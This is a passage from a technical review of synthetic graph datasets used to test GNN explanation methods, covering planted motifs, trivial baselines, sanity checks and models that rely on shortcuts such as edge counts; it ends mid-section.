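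Motifs can vary even more within a class. In *TopInG*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset in which the responsible subgraph differs in form, size and structure between graphs with the same label. Existing self-explaining models struggled with it, which they attribute to an assumption that explanations are nearly the same within each class.

In BA-MultiShapes, a graph's class depends on which combination of motifs it contains. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, generated 1,000 BA graphs and attached houses, grids and wheels at random positions. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of the three motifs, and to class 0 if it contains none, one or all three.

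This rule is harder for the model because no weighted sum of the motifs can express it, so the model has to combine the evidence nonlinearly. Suppose a model gives the house, grid and wheel scores of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and predicts class 1 when the scores of the motifs present total more than $t$. A graph with a house and a grid requires $a + b > t$, while a graph with all three requires $a + b + c \le t$, so $c$ must be negative. The same argument makes $a$ and $b$ negative. Then $t$ must be negative too, and the model wrongly puts a graph with no motifs, whose total is zero, in class 1.

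The rule is also harder to explain. In a graph with a house and a grid, both motifs are necessary for class 1, but so is the absence of a wheel, which a mask over existing edges can't show. Class 0 is even harder to explain. If a graph contains only a house, removing the house doesn't change the graph's label, so the house isn't a reason for that label. If a graph contains all three motifs, removing any one of them moves it to class 1. A mask that marks every planted motif doesn't distinguish these cases.

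Explanations of the whole model suit BA-MultiShapes better than explanations of single predictions. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025) argues that a faithful explanation should recover the "exactly two" rule, not just detect the motifs. Its method, TreeX, finds recurring subgraphs and learns rules for combining them, and the rules it learned on this dataset match that logic.

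### A link between the base and the label

The base graph can predict the label even though it doesn't determine it. The Spurious-Motif dataset, from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, has a setting that controls this link. Each graph combines one of three bases (tree, ladder or wheel) with one of three motifs (cycle, house or crane), and the motif alone determines the label. In the training set, each motif is equally common, and the generator chooses the base with probability

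$$P(S) = b \cdot \mathbb{1}[S = C] + \frac{1-b}{2} \cdot \mathbb{1}[S \neq C]$$

where $S$ is the number of the base, $C$ is the number of the motif and $b$ is the bias. The tree matches the cycle, the ladder matches the house, and the wheel matches the crane. At $b = 1/3$ every base is equally likely for every motif, so the base carries no information about the label. At $b = 0.9$, 90% of houses are on ladders, 5% on trees and 5% on wheels.

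A model that looks only at the base can classify a share $b$ of the training graphs correctly. In the test set, Wu and colleagues pair motifs and bases at random, so the same model would be right only a third of the time. A bias of 0.9 therefore makes the training task easy to solve without the motif, and a faithful explanation of a model that relies on the base would highlight the base.

Wu and colleagues also include graphs with large bases in the test set to make it differ more from the training set. A drop in test accuracy can therefore come from the broken link, the larger bases or both.

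*Cooperative Classification and Rationalization for Graph Generalization* (2024) generated versions with biases of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each has 12,000 graphs, compared with 18,000 in the original, with an average of about 30 nodes per graph. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) introduced MixMotif, a variant that uses a grid instead of a crane. Its mix ratio $\gamma$ sets the probability of the matching base to $\tfrac{2}{3}\gamma + \tfrac{1}{3}$, so $\gamma = 0$ means no bias. Biases of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 correspond to $\gamma = 0.25$, $0.55$ and $0.85$.

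MixMotif is designed to train a deliberately biased model and check whether explainers expose the bias. An explainer therefore succeeds on a biased model when it highlights parts of the graph outside the motif. To test motif recovery instead, the experimenter should remove the bias. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* does this by generating Spurious-Motif with the bias parameter set to 1/3.

Removing the bias still leaves chance copies of the motif. A wheel contains cycles of every length from three up to its number of nodes, so any wheel with at least as many nodes as the cycle motif contains a copy of it.

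### Distance between motifs

Each graph in Synth-Dist, a dataset from *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, contains two houses, and its label depends on the distance between them. The experimenter can set this distance in the generator.

To measure the distance between the two houses, the model must combine information from both at some node. A node halfway along the path between them can receive both in the fewest steps, so the number of layers needed grows with roughly half the distance, plus the steps needed to recognise a house. This fits the rise in a GIN's average accuracy from 0.62 with two layers to 1.00 with five.

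The two-layer model is a poor test of an explainer, because a method that faithfully explained the model's frequent mistakes could easily miss the planted cause. A five-layer model can solve the task, but the correct mask is still hard to find. It contains both houses and the shortest path between them. Individually, the path's edges look like any other base edges, and they matter only because they connect the houses. The mask also grows with the distance between the houses. An experimenter could separate the two effects by training only five-layer models, confirming that they are accurate at each distance, and then comparing how well the explainer recovers the houses and the path.

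### ShapeGGen and its settings

Agarwal and colleagues combined many of these choices in one generator, ShapeGGen, which makes single large graphs for node classification. It is part of GraphXAI, a library that also provides explainers, datasets and scoring functions. ShapeGGen works as follows:

1. Make $N_s$ copies of a motif, such as a house.
2. Grow a small subgraph around each copy by adding nodes with one edge each. Motif nodes that already have many edges are more likely to receive the new ones. The number of added nodes is random, with an average that brings the subgraph to $n_s$ nodes.
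3. Add edges between subgraphs, with a frequency controlled by $p$, and reject any edge that would give a node more than $K$ motifs in its immediate neighbourhood.
4. Keep the largest connected part of the graph.
5. Label each node by the number of motifs that its immediate neighbourhood touches, minus one. With $K = 2$, the label is 0 for one motif and 1 for two.
6. Give each node $n_f$ features, of which $n_i$ are informative about the label and the rest are noise.
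7. Adjust the noise features to make connected nodes similar or dissimilar.

The homophily coefficient $\eta$ controls the last step. Connected nodes tend to be alike in a homophilic graph and to differ in a heterophilic one. Other settings control how far apart the classes are in feature space ($s_f$), how many clusters of feature values each class has ($c_f$), and how often a "protected" feature, which represents something like gender, differs from the label ($\phi$).

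The main version, SG-BASE, has 1,200 initial subgraphs with an expected size of 11 nodes, a house in each, and 13,150 nodes in total. Agarwal and colleagues scored explainers on it by the Jaccard index between the top 25% of nodes and the motif nodes, for a GIN and for a GCN:

| Explainer | GIN | GCN |
|---|---|---|
| Random nodes | 0.148 | 0.075 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.103 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.165 |
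| GradCAM | 0.222 | 0.188 |
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.383 |

SubgraphX came first for both models, although it did no better than guessing in Longa and colleagues' node-classification tests. Choosing random nodes doesn't involve the model, so the random scores in the two columns should match, but one is twice the other. Something besides the model must have differed between the two evaluations, so comparisons across the columns are unreliable.

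The 25% cut-off also limits the Jaccard index to around 0.55, because about 45% of nodes (5 in 11) belong to a house.

A node's label depends on the motifs that its immediate neighbourhood touches, but the ground-truth mask marks every motif node within $L$ steps, where $L$ is the number of layers. With $L = 3$, the mask can include motifs that don't affect the label. Raising $L$ enlarges the mask without changing the task, and penalises an explainer that marks only the relevant motifs.

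### How scores moved with motif size, homophily and features

Agarwal and colleagues varied several ShapeGGen settings and measured the effect by unfaithfulness, not by overlap with the motif. Unfaithfulness is $1 - e^{-D}$, where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when it receives only the explanation. A score of 0 means the probabilities don't change.

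| Setting changed | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Triangle instead of house | Explanations 59.98% less unfaithful |
| Homophilic instead of heterophilic features | Explanations 55.98% more faithful |
| Fewer informative features | Slightly more unfaithful feature explanations |

The comparison of motif sizes is the weakest because the graphs also differ in other ways. The triangle graphs have more and larger subgraphs than SG-BASE, and less separation between the classes' feature values. Their two classes are almost equal in size, whereas SG-BASE has twice as many nodes in one class as in the other.

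The 25% cut-off also favours triangles. A triangle makes up 3 of the 12 nodes in an average subgraph, or 25%, so an explanation can contain the whole triangle but only a little over half of a house's nodes. A fixed cut-off would therefore produce some of the difference between the two motifs even if explainers ranked the nodes equally well in both cases, though larger motifs may well be harder to explain too.

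The average for the larger motif is also hard to reconcile with the other results. Agarwal and colleagues report it as 0.7476 across eight explainers, but their detailed results for node explanations on SG-BASE, the house dataset, average 0.48 for the GIN and 0.58 for the GCN.

The homophily comparison is much better controlled, because the graphs have the same number of nodes and edges and their settings differ only in $\eta$. But some of the loss in faithfulness may still come from the model. A GNN's layers mix each node's features with those of its neighbours, which helps less when neighbours are dissimilar, and Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier findings that low homophily can make GNNs less accurate.

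The share of informative node features ranged from 8 of 11 to 4 of 21, with minimal differences in results. On SG-BASE, the plain gradient had the best unfaithfulness score, 0.015, but random feature masks scored 0.016. Because random masks do almost as well as the best explainer on this measure, it can't show much about the effect of a setting.

Increasing $n_i$ or $s_f$ makes the labels easier to predict but can make the motif harder to recover, because the model can rely on the informative features instead. To test recovery of structure, an experimenter should give every node the same feature value or make the features independent of the label.

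### Changing the model on the same graphs

Changing the model while keeping the graphs fixed is the clearest way to isolate the model's effect. Longa and colleagues point out that an earlier comparison by Yuan and colleagues couldn't show how architecture affects explanations, because it tested many explainers on only one architecture, a GCN.

Huang and colleagues changed the width of the model, meaning how many numbers it uses to represent each node. These are the ROC AUCs for K-FactExplainer:

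| Dataset | Width | One scoring network | 60 scoring networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Community | 20 | 0.850 | 0.952 |
| BA-Community | 80 | 0.893 | 0.897 |
| Tree-Cycles | 20 | 0.758 | 0.778 |
| Tree-Cycles | 80 | 0.871 | 0.870 |

With one scoring network, the wider model was easier to explain on both datasets. Huang and colleagues suggest that narrow layers lose information when they combine messages, so the explainer has less to use, and that several scoring networks can partly make up for the loss. This fits the finding that extra scoring networks made almost no difference with the wider model, but it doesn't explain why the narrow model scored highest on BA-Community.

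In the gene-activity study's main experiment, the model classified the needle graphs perfectly, and LRP ranked the right node first 70% of the time. Another experiment in the study used the same task to compare versions of LRP. There, the model's accuracy on needle graphs was about 80%, and every version found the right node in only about 30% of cases. The weaker model is the most likely reason for the drop.

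An experimenter can avoid retraining for each value of a setting such as density, noise or attachment by training one model on graphs that cover the whole range, then scoring its explanations separately at each value. If accuracy stays high while recovery falls, the model can still do the task, and the cause is more likely to be the explainer or the mask. If accuracy falls too, the recovery score isn't enough to tell whether the explainer or the model is failing.

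## Can a method find the motif without consulting the model?

A high score on a planted-motif test can't show that an explainer extracted the motif from the model if a rule that doesn't use the trained model also scores well. If the rule has a ROC AUC of 0.95 and the explainer has 0.96, the explainer may have identified what the model uses, or it may just favour the same kind of structure as the rule. Faber and colleagues, whose critique Chaszczewicz summarises, pointed out this problem in 2021.

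### Rules that never look at the model

Researchers call such a rule a trivial baseline. In node classification, the rule usually starts from the target, which is the node whose label needs explaining. The main ones are:

- random edges
- the target's nearest neighbours
- personalised PageRank, which favours nodes that a random walk from the target visits often
- degree, the number of edges a node has
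- the whole receptive field

Even a random baseline can be biased toward the correct edges. Agarwal and colleagues draw their random edges from those that touch the target node. If the target is a roof node with no edges outside its house, every edge the baseline can pick is correct.

Random node masks also beat GNNExplainer on the GIN, although ShapeGGen was designed to avoid trivial explanations. The baseline masks were all random, so the results don't show whether PageRank or a nearest-neighbour rule would find the houses.

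Marking the whole receptive field can score very well if the evaluator is careless. In the earlier BA-Shapes example, a two-layer model's receptive field contained twelve edges, six of them in the house. Marking all twelve gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. But if the evaluator scores every edge in the graph, including those outside the receptive field, the ROC AUC is 0.999.

### Personalised PageRank

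Personalised PageRank imagines a walker who starts at the target $v$. At each step, the walker jumps back to $v$ with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise moves to a random neighbour. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run:

$$\pi_v(u) = \alpha \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-\alpha)^k\, (P^k)_{vu}$$

Here $(P^k)_{vu}$ is the probability that $k$ random steps from $v$ end at $u$. Nothing in the formula refers to a trained model.

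In *GraphFramEx*, Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) compared twelve methods, including PageRank, on five artificial datasets: BA-Shapes, BA-Grid, Tree-Cycles, Tree-Grid and one with a bottle-shaped motif. They gave each explanation as many edges as the motif and measured the overlap between the two by F1. PageRank was the most accurate. They conclude that nearest-neighbour search or PageRank can easily find motifs of this kind.

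A house from BA-Shapes shows why. Suppose the roof node R is the target, eaves node A is linked to a base node with ten other edges, and $\alpha$ is 0.15. If each edge's score is the average of its two ends, as in the comparison by Amara and colleagues, the top seven edges are:

| Edge | Score | Part of the house? |
|---|---|---|
| R–A | 0.21 | Yes |
| R–B | 0.21 | Yes |
| A–B | 0.18 | Yes |
| A–C | 0.13 | Yes |
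| B–D | 0.13 | Yes |
| Link from A to the base | 0.11 | No |
| C–D | 0.08 | Yes |

No other edge scores above 0.03. The house has only one exit, and the walker takes it in a quarter of moves from A, so it spends most of its time inside the house. Starting from any of the other four house nodes also puts at least five of the six house edges in the top six.

That is a recall of at least 0.83. At the same cut-off, Himmelhuber and colleagues found an average recall of at most 0.65 for GNNExplainer on any type of house node. The PageRank example leaves out noise edges. These would lower its score for some houses, but most houses in BA-Shapes have none.

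### Pruning BA-2motifs

BA-2motifs has no target node, so PageRank has no obvious place to start. But an even simpler method finds the motif. It deletes every node that has only one edge, and repeats this until no such nodes remain.

The rule works because the base graph is almost certainly a tree, as the edge totals that Luo and colleagues published imply.

Pruning removes the tree from its tips inwards until only the base node linked to the motif is left. That node then has just one edge, so the rule deletes it too. The rule never deletes a motif node, because every node in a house or a cycle has at least two edges within the motif. Only the six edges of the house or the five edges of the cycle remain.

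The published total includes 196 unexplained edges, so pruning may not recover the exact motif in every graph. If the classes are equal in size, at most 196 of the 1,000 graphs have an extra edge, and pruning recovers the exact motif in at least 804. In the others, an extra edge may close a loop, which survives pruning along with the path that joins it to the motif. In a house graph, a four-edge loop and a two-edge path would remain alongside the motif's six edges, for a precision of 0.5.

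Even if pruning removed nothing from those 196 graphs, its average precision over the dataset would be about 0.84, its recall 1, and its average ROC AUC about 0.90. The masks would be the same for a well-trained model, an untrained one or one that only counts edges.

A high score on BA-2motifs can't rule out a built-in preference for loops in methods more elaborate than the plain gradient, which has none. But published explainers don't necessarily succeed on this dataset by looking for loops.

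The Grid dataset of Longa and colleagues has the same weakness. Its base graphs contain no squares, and every node of a three-by-three grid belongs to a square, so a search for squares finds the whole grid. Longa and colleagues recommend checking artificial datasets for shortcuts.

### A denser base isn't enough

Pruning fails on BA-Shapes. The base graph has 1,176 more edges than a tree with the same number of nodes, so it is full of loops. Hardly any node has only one edge, so the rule deletes almost nothing.

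But the same density makes the houses easy to identify by degree, since house nodes have fewer edges than nearly all base nodes. A rule could mark every edge whose endpoints both have at most four edges. Within a three-layer model's receptive field, this picks out exactly the six edges of the target's house, with rare exceptions that mostly involve noise edges.

Making the base of BA-2motifs denser would stop pruning from working, but it would also create more chance copies of the motifs. The experimenter could avoid this problem by attaching a decoy, such as a three-by-three grid, to every graph in both classes. The grid contains no houses or five-node cycles, and its presence is unrelated to the label. Pruning would then leave at least 18 edges in a house graph, only six of them correct, so its precision would be at most 0.33. An explainer would have to consult the model to tell which of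 the two shapes mattered.

### Randomising the model

An experimenter can also replace the model instead of replacing the explainer with a trivial rule. Adebayo and colleagues did this for images in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using random weights in one test and random labels in another. In the weight test, they randomised all the weights at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer at a time while leaving the others intact, and compared the new explanations with the originals.

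For example, the gradient of a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the explanation. A PageRank mask wouldn't change at all, so it would fail the check.

With planted motifs, the experimenter can measure recovery before and after randomising the model. If an explainer has a ROC AUC of 0.95 on the trained model and 0.90 on the randomised one, the model's training accounts for little of the score. For the label check on BA-2motifs, the experimenter would shuffle the "house" and "cycle" labels and train again. The motif would no longer predict the label, so the new model could fit its training data only by memorising graphs.

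Papers on planted motifs seldom report either check, so there is little evidence of how graph explainers would perform on these checks. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) presents a tool for inspecting graph-based weather and ocean models, and applies weight randomisation to gradient-based explanations of weather forecasts. The test cases are Hurricane Laura, 50 random targets and the 50 targets with the largest errors.

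The weather model complicates the check because its output receives the target's own value from six hours earlier through a direct connection. An explanation could therefore correctly keep highlighting that value after randomisation.

Ordinary GNNs can have a similar problem. Take a simple GNN in which each node holds one number, and layer $\ell$ averages the neighbours' numbers and multiplies the result by a weight $w_\ell$. After $L$ layers, the gradient of target $v$'s output with respect to node $u$'s input is

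$$\frac{\partial h_v^{(L)}}{\partial x_u} = w_1 w_2 \cdots w_L\,(P^L)_{vu}$$

Randomising the weights multiplies every node's gradient by the same factor, so the ranking of nodes by gradient size doesn't change. For roof node R and two layers, the five house nodes get 7/8 of the total importance whether or not the model has been trained. The gradient therefore fails the check even though it is a faithful explanation of this model.

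The formula also helps explain PageRank's success, since PageRank averages the same probabilities over walks of every length. A realistic GNN has many weights per layer and nonlinear steps between layers, so its gradients should depend more on the weights. But messages still travel only along edges, which favours nodes near the target even in an untrained model.

Chaszczewicz reports that Yona and Greenfeld made a related argument about images in 2021. They held that failing the check doesn't prove that a method generally ignores the weights, because the network's architecture alone may produce sensible-looking explanations for that particular task.

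Passing the check can be misleading too. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that a noisy explanation may score well because the noise changes. It also shows that randomising only the top layers of an image network has little effect on some of its activation statistics, so a less noisy explanation should stay somewhat similar to the original. In a GNN, the untouched lower layers might still respond to the motif's shape.

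Running the explainer several times on the same trained model would help separate these effects. If its masks differ as much between those runs as they do after randomisation, the change after randomisation is probably noise.

Self-explaining GNNs, which have the explanation built into the model, need such checks too. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* that these explanations can have nothing to do with how the GNNs predict labels.

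### What to report alongside a score

A fair comparison would score random edges, nearest neighbours, PageRank and a degree rule on the same graphs, with the same cut-off and the same conversion between node and edge masks. It would also include any rule that exploits the generator, such as pruning for BA-2motifs. An explainer has to beat the highest of these baseline scores, not just 0.5.

*GInX-Eval* uses two other references. "Truth" scores edges by the planted motif, and "Inverse" is its opposite. Truth is useful with a fixed cut-off because it gives the highest score any explainer could reach. The report should also give the explainer's recovery score on a model with randomised weights.

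### Could a preference for compact subgraphs be useful?

A defender of these explainers could reply that real explanations, such as a toxic group of atoms in a molecule, are often compact and connected too. An explainer that favours such subgraphs might then do better on real graphs than one with no preference, and trivial baselines would do well for the same reason.

Amara and colleagues provide some support for this. On real graphs, their best method overall was saliency, the plain gradient, and its ten-edge explanations usually formed nearly a single connected piece. They describe this analysis as preliminary. The distance baseline was also one of only three methods to score above 0.6 in any setting on a test of whether removing the explanation changes the prediction.

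On the same real graphs, PageRank was good at finding a set of edges that preserved the prediction, but it didn't single out the parts that mattered most. Favoring nearby, connected edges can therefore help an explainer keep enough of the graph to preserve the prediction without helping it identify which edges the model depends on.

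## Does the trained model rely on the motif that was planted?

A model can classify every test graph correctly without using the planted motif. The ground-truth mask is then the wrong answer, and a faithful explainer loses points for not returning it. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, built their critique of planted-motif tests on this problem. They describe five pitfalls, which Chaszczewicz summarises:

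- The model predicts one class by default, through a constant called a bias term, and looks for evidence only of the other class.
- Part of the motif is enough for a correct prediction, so the model may ignore the rest.
- A trivial rule such as PageRank finds the motif without the model.
- The model performs poorly, and the evaluator blames the explainer.
- The model's architecture makes it depend on parts of the graph outside the motif.

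All of these except the trivial rule undermine the premise that the trained model uses the motif.

Poor performance is the easiest problem to detect, and many evaluators explain only the predictions that the model got right, but some of those can be lucky guesses. If a two-class model recognises the motif in 60% of graphs and guesses at random on the others, it is right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct predictions are guesses.

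### Classes that the model predicts by default

In a two-class task, a model needs evidence for only one class. A model that separates houses from cycles could compute

$$P(\text{house}) = \sigma\big(b + s(G)\big)$$

where $s(G)$ is the evidence for a house in graph $G$ and $b$ is the bias term. Suppose $b = -5$, and $s(G)$ is 10 when the graph contains a house and 0 otherwise. A house graph gets a probability of 0.993 and a cycle graph gets 0.007, so the model classifies both correctly. But the cycle contributes nothing to the second prediction. Deleting it would leave $s(G)$ at 0.

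An explainer that gives every edge of a cycle graph the same score correctly describes this model but gets a ROC AUC of 0.5. If its ROC AUC on the house graphs is 1, its average is 0.75. Reporting the score for each class separately would reveal this pattern, which Longa and colleagues called laziness.

In *GNNInterpreter*, Wang and Shen (2022) found a likely case in MUTAG, the set of real molecules. Their method explains a whole class by generating graphs that the model assigns to that class with high confidence. For the mutagenic class, it generated a graph with five copies of a nitrogen–oxygen group that experts associate with mutations. For the other class, it generated a graph with no distinctive pattern, yet the model assigned the graph to that class with probability 1.

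Wang and Shen's further claim that no method for explaining single predictions can be faithful to a model with a default class is too strong. An empty mask would be faithful, and so would an explanation consisting of the missing structure whose presence would have changed the prediction. But a planted-motif test gives no credit for either.

An experimenter can check for a default class by giving the trained model base graphs with no motif. If it confidently predicts "cycle" for all of them, it probably doesn't need a cycle to predict that class. The check isn't conclusive, because the training data contained no base graphs without a motif.

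### When part of the motif is enough

The house is a triangle (R–A, R–B and A–B) on top of a square (A–B, A–C, B–D and C–D). Himmelhuber and colleagues found that the triangle or the square alone was usually enough for their model to predict the right class on BA-Shapes.

Suppose that either shape is enough for some model. Three different explanations are then defensible, and they score very differently against the six-edge mask:

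| Explanation | Why it is defensible | Recall | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | Enough for the prediction | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Square | Enough for the prediction | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Edge A–B | The only edge whose removal breaks both shapes | 0.17 | 0.58 |

The ROC AUCs are for an explainer that gives 1 to the edges it returns and 0 to all others. One explainer could return the triangle and another the square, and both could be right even though their answers have only one edge in common. An explainer that returned the whole house would get a perfect score, even though the model would have made the same prediction without some of those edges.

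A triangle without a base graph is unlike anything in the training data, so a correct prediction for it doesn't prove that the model relies on the triangle when the whole house is present. But the correct prediction does show that the label alone is no reason to expect all six edges in the explanation.

The experimenter can make the parts less informative by adding a separate triangle and a separate square to every graph in both classes. Finding either shape would then not help the model predict the label, so it would need some evidence of how the two fit together in a house.

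### Counting edges in Tree-Cycles

In Tree-Cycles, a model must separate the nodes of six-node cycles from the nodes of a binary tree. It can classify most nodes just by counting their edges, because a node in a cycle has two, while nearly every tree node has either one (if it is in the bottom row) or three.

The links between the cycles and the tree create some exceptions. Suppose each of the 60 cycles has one link, and the links are evenly spaced at every eighth tree node, starting from the root. Before noise edges, the node counts are:

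| Type of node | Number | Edges per node | Does "two edges means cycle" classify it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle node without a link | 300 | 2 | Yes |
| Cycle node with a link | 60 | 3 | No |
| Bottom-row tree node without a link | 228 | 1 | Yes |
| Bottom-row tree node with a link | 28 | 2 | No |
| Any other tree node | 255 | 3 or 4 | Yes |

The rule is right for 783 of the 871 nodes, or 90%. The published dataset also seems to contain about 36 second links. These give more cycle nodes a third edge and more bottom-row nodes a second one, which lowers the rule's accuracy to about 84%. Labelling every node "tree" would be right for 59%.

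A model can do better by also using the edge counts of each node's neighbours, which takes only two layers. It could label a node "cycle" if the node has at least two edges and at most one of its neighbours has an edge count other than two. With one link per cycle and no noise edges, this rule classifies all 871 nodes correctly. Second links and noise edges cause some mistakes.

Counting a node's own edges uses two of the six cycle edges, and including its neighbours' counts uses four. Neither rule uses the two edges on the far side of the cycle, so a faithful explanation would leave them out.

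For a node without a link, a mask that marks only the node's two edges has a ROC AUC of 0.67. GNNExplainer averaged 0.71 on cycle nodes in tests by Himmelhuber and colleagues. That score could come from either a mediocre explanation of a model that uses the full cycle or a good explanation of a model that counts edges.

### What message passing can't distinguish

Ordinary GNNs have a more basic difficulty with cycles, which follows from how they pass messages. The standard way to describe it uses the Weisfeiler–Leman test, a procedure for telling graphs apart. The test starts by giving every node the same colour. In each round, a node gets a new colour that depends on its old colour and its neighbours' colours:

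$$c_v^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{HASH}\Big(c_v^{(\ell-1)},\ \{\!\{c_u^{(\ell-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\!\}\Big)$$

HASH gives each distinct input its own colour. The double braces mean that the order of the neighbours doesn't matter but repeated colours do. If two graphs end up with different numbers of nodes of some colour, they are different graphs.

Like a round of the test, a GNN layer updates each node using its previous representation and an unordered collection of its neighbours' representations. Two nodes with the same colour after $\ell$ rounds therefore have the same representation after $\ell$ layers, whatever the weights. If all nodes start with the same features, a GNN can't separate graphs that the test fails to separate.

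The classic example compares one six-node cycle with two separate triangles. Both graphs have six nodes, each with two neighbours. All nodes start with the same colour, so they all get the same new colour in the first round and in every later round. The GNN therefore gives the same output for both graphs, no matter how many layers it has.

If an experimenter used these two graphs as the classes, the model would do no better than chance, and an accuracy check would reveal the problem. The check can fail once the motifs are attached to a base graph. If the cycle is attached by one edge and each triangle by one edge, the second class has an extra edge. A model could then reach perfect accuracy by counting edges, and the evaluator might conclude that it had learned to recognise a cycle.

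In Tree-Cycles, the link makes one node of each cycle distinctive, which gives the model more information, but the model still can't detect whether the cycle closes after six nodes. Suppose two cycles have one link each, and their attachment points in the tree have identical representations in every layer. Cutting the corresponding edge beside the linked node in each cycle and joining the loose ends crosswise turns the two cycles into one cycle of twelve nodes. Every node still has neighbours with the same representations as before, so the model's predictions don't change.

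The limit restricts the rule a model can learn, but it doesn't necessarily make the ground-truth mask wrong. Removing any edge from a cycle changes two nodes' edge counts, and a deep enough model may respond to that. Distinctive node features weaken the limit. For example, if every node had its own identifying number, a model could tell the six-node cycle from the two triangles.

### Perfect accuracy with different rules

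The edge-counting shortcut also occurs in practice. In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) trained three kinds of GNN on four artificial datasets. The best model of each kind classified every training, validation and test graph correctly. They then asked whether the models had learned the same rule.

Two of the architectures, GIN and GraphConv, learn their message-passing weights. The third, the graph echo state network (GESN), leaves those weights at their initial values and trains only the final classifier. The datasets were BA-2motifs and three that closely resemble those of Longa and colleagues: BA2grid (a grid or no motif), GridHouse (both a grid and a house, or only one of them) and HouseColors (a green house or a blue one).

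On all of these except HouseColors, the average number of edges per node is enough to separate the classes:

| Dataset | Range in class 0 | Range in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | 1.87–1.93 | 2.20–2.40 |
| BA-2motifs | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| GridHouse | 2.06–2.30 | 2.34–2.50 |
| HouseColors | 2.03–2.35 | 2.03–2.35 |

The BA-2motifs figures match what 25-node graphs with 25 and 26 edges would give, so a single extra edge identifies every house graph in this version of the dataset.

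Fontanesi and colleagues wrote a second ground truth for a model that uses this average. It marks the nodes with more than three edges, since these raise the average. They compared explanations with both ground truths, using Integrated Gradients and CAM. These are the ROC AUCs:

| Dataset and model | Integrated Gradients, motif | Integrated Gradients, high-degree nodes | CAM, motif | CAM, high-degree nodes |
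|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid, GESN | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| BA2grid, GIN | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| BA2grid, GraphConv | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| BA-2motifs, GESN | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| BA-2motifs, GIN | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| BA-2motifs, GraphConv | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| GridHouse, GESN | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| GridHouse, GIN | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
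| GridHouse, GraphConv | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

For the GESN, both explainers matched the high-degree nodes almost perfectly on all three datasets. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that the GESN learned to use the average, while GIN and GraphConv learned to use the motif.

The conclusion about the GESN is convincing, but the conclusion about GraphConv is not, at least on BA-2motifs, where both explainers matched the high-degree nodes better than the motif. Integrated Gradients also favoured the high-degree nodes in eight of the nine rows. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute this to the explainer, because gradients tend to be larger at nodes with many edges when the features carry no information. If they are right, Integrated Gradients scores are weak evidence of which rule a model uses, and most of the evidence comes from CAM.

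The GESN's motif scores on BA-2motifs are a particular problem for planted-motif tests, because the two explainers scored 0.78 and 0.77 against a motif that the model apparently didn't use. The scores are probably high because most nodes in the base graph have only one edge, while every house node has at least two, so ranking nodes by their number of edges puts the house above most of the base. A reader who saw only the 0.78 might think that the explainer had recovered most of the model's reasoning about houses.

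### A model that accepts the wrong motifs

A model that responds to the planted motif may still have learned a looser rule than the experimenter intended. Wang and Shen trained a GCN to sort graphs with coloured nodes into five classes: a house, a "House-X" (a house with both diagonals drawn in its square), a fully connected motif with four nodes, one with five nodes, and no motif. The GCN's test accuracy was 0.9964.

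The graphs that GNNInterpreter generated for House-X didn't contain the motif, but the model classified them as House-X with a probability of 1. Wang and Shen guessed from these graphs that, for the model to predict House-X, the orange and red nodes needed three neighbours each, not counting the purple node, and the green and blue nodes needed four neighbours of a different colour.

They tested the guess with nine motifs that satisfy the rule, only one of which is House-X. They attached each motif to the same 5,000 base graphs, always at the same node. The model classified the real House-X correctly in 4,990 graphs, but it also classified each of the eight other motifs as House-X in 2,749 to 4,403 graphs (55% to 88%).

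Across the eight wrong motifs, the model was right only 34% of the time. This failure did not show up in its test accuracy because the test set contained no wrong motifs that resembled the real one. The model accepted the real motif much more often than the wrong ones, so it responds to some difference between them that the guessed rule omits.

The consequences for an explainer are less clear. Under the guessed rule, each edge among the orange, red, green and blue nodes contributes to a neighbour count, so an explanation of a correct prediction could reasonably include most of House-X. The explainer would then score well even though the model hasn't learned the House-X motif. A mask can show which edges a prediction depends on, but not which other arrangements of edges would have produced the same prediction.

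The same study found a similar problem with larger shapes. A GCN with an accuracy of 0.9725 apparently recognised a wheel by a node that several triangles share, whether or not the triangles formed a complete wheel.

### The replacement datasets

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber and colleagues proposed three benchmarks that make it harder for a model to succeed without the intended evidence. Their published code uses the names "infection", "community" and "saturation" for these benchmarks, and saturation tests negative evidence. The code repeats each experiment ten times by default and uses a four-layer model, except for saturation, which needs only one layer.

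In the infection benchmark, a few nodes of a directed Erdős–Rényi graph are infected, and each node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node. The correct explanation for a label is the path from that infected node to the labeled node. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) uses a rebuilt version with 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, and an edge probability of 0.004. Its six classes are distances of 0 through 4, and 5 or more.

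This design deals with several of the pitfalls:

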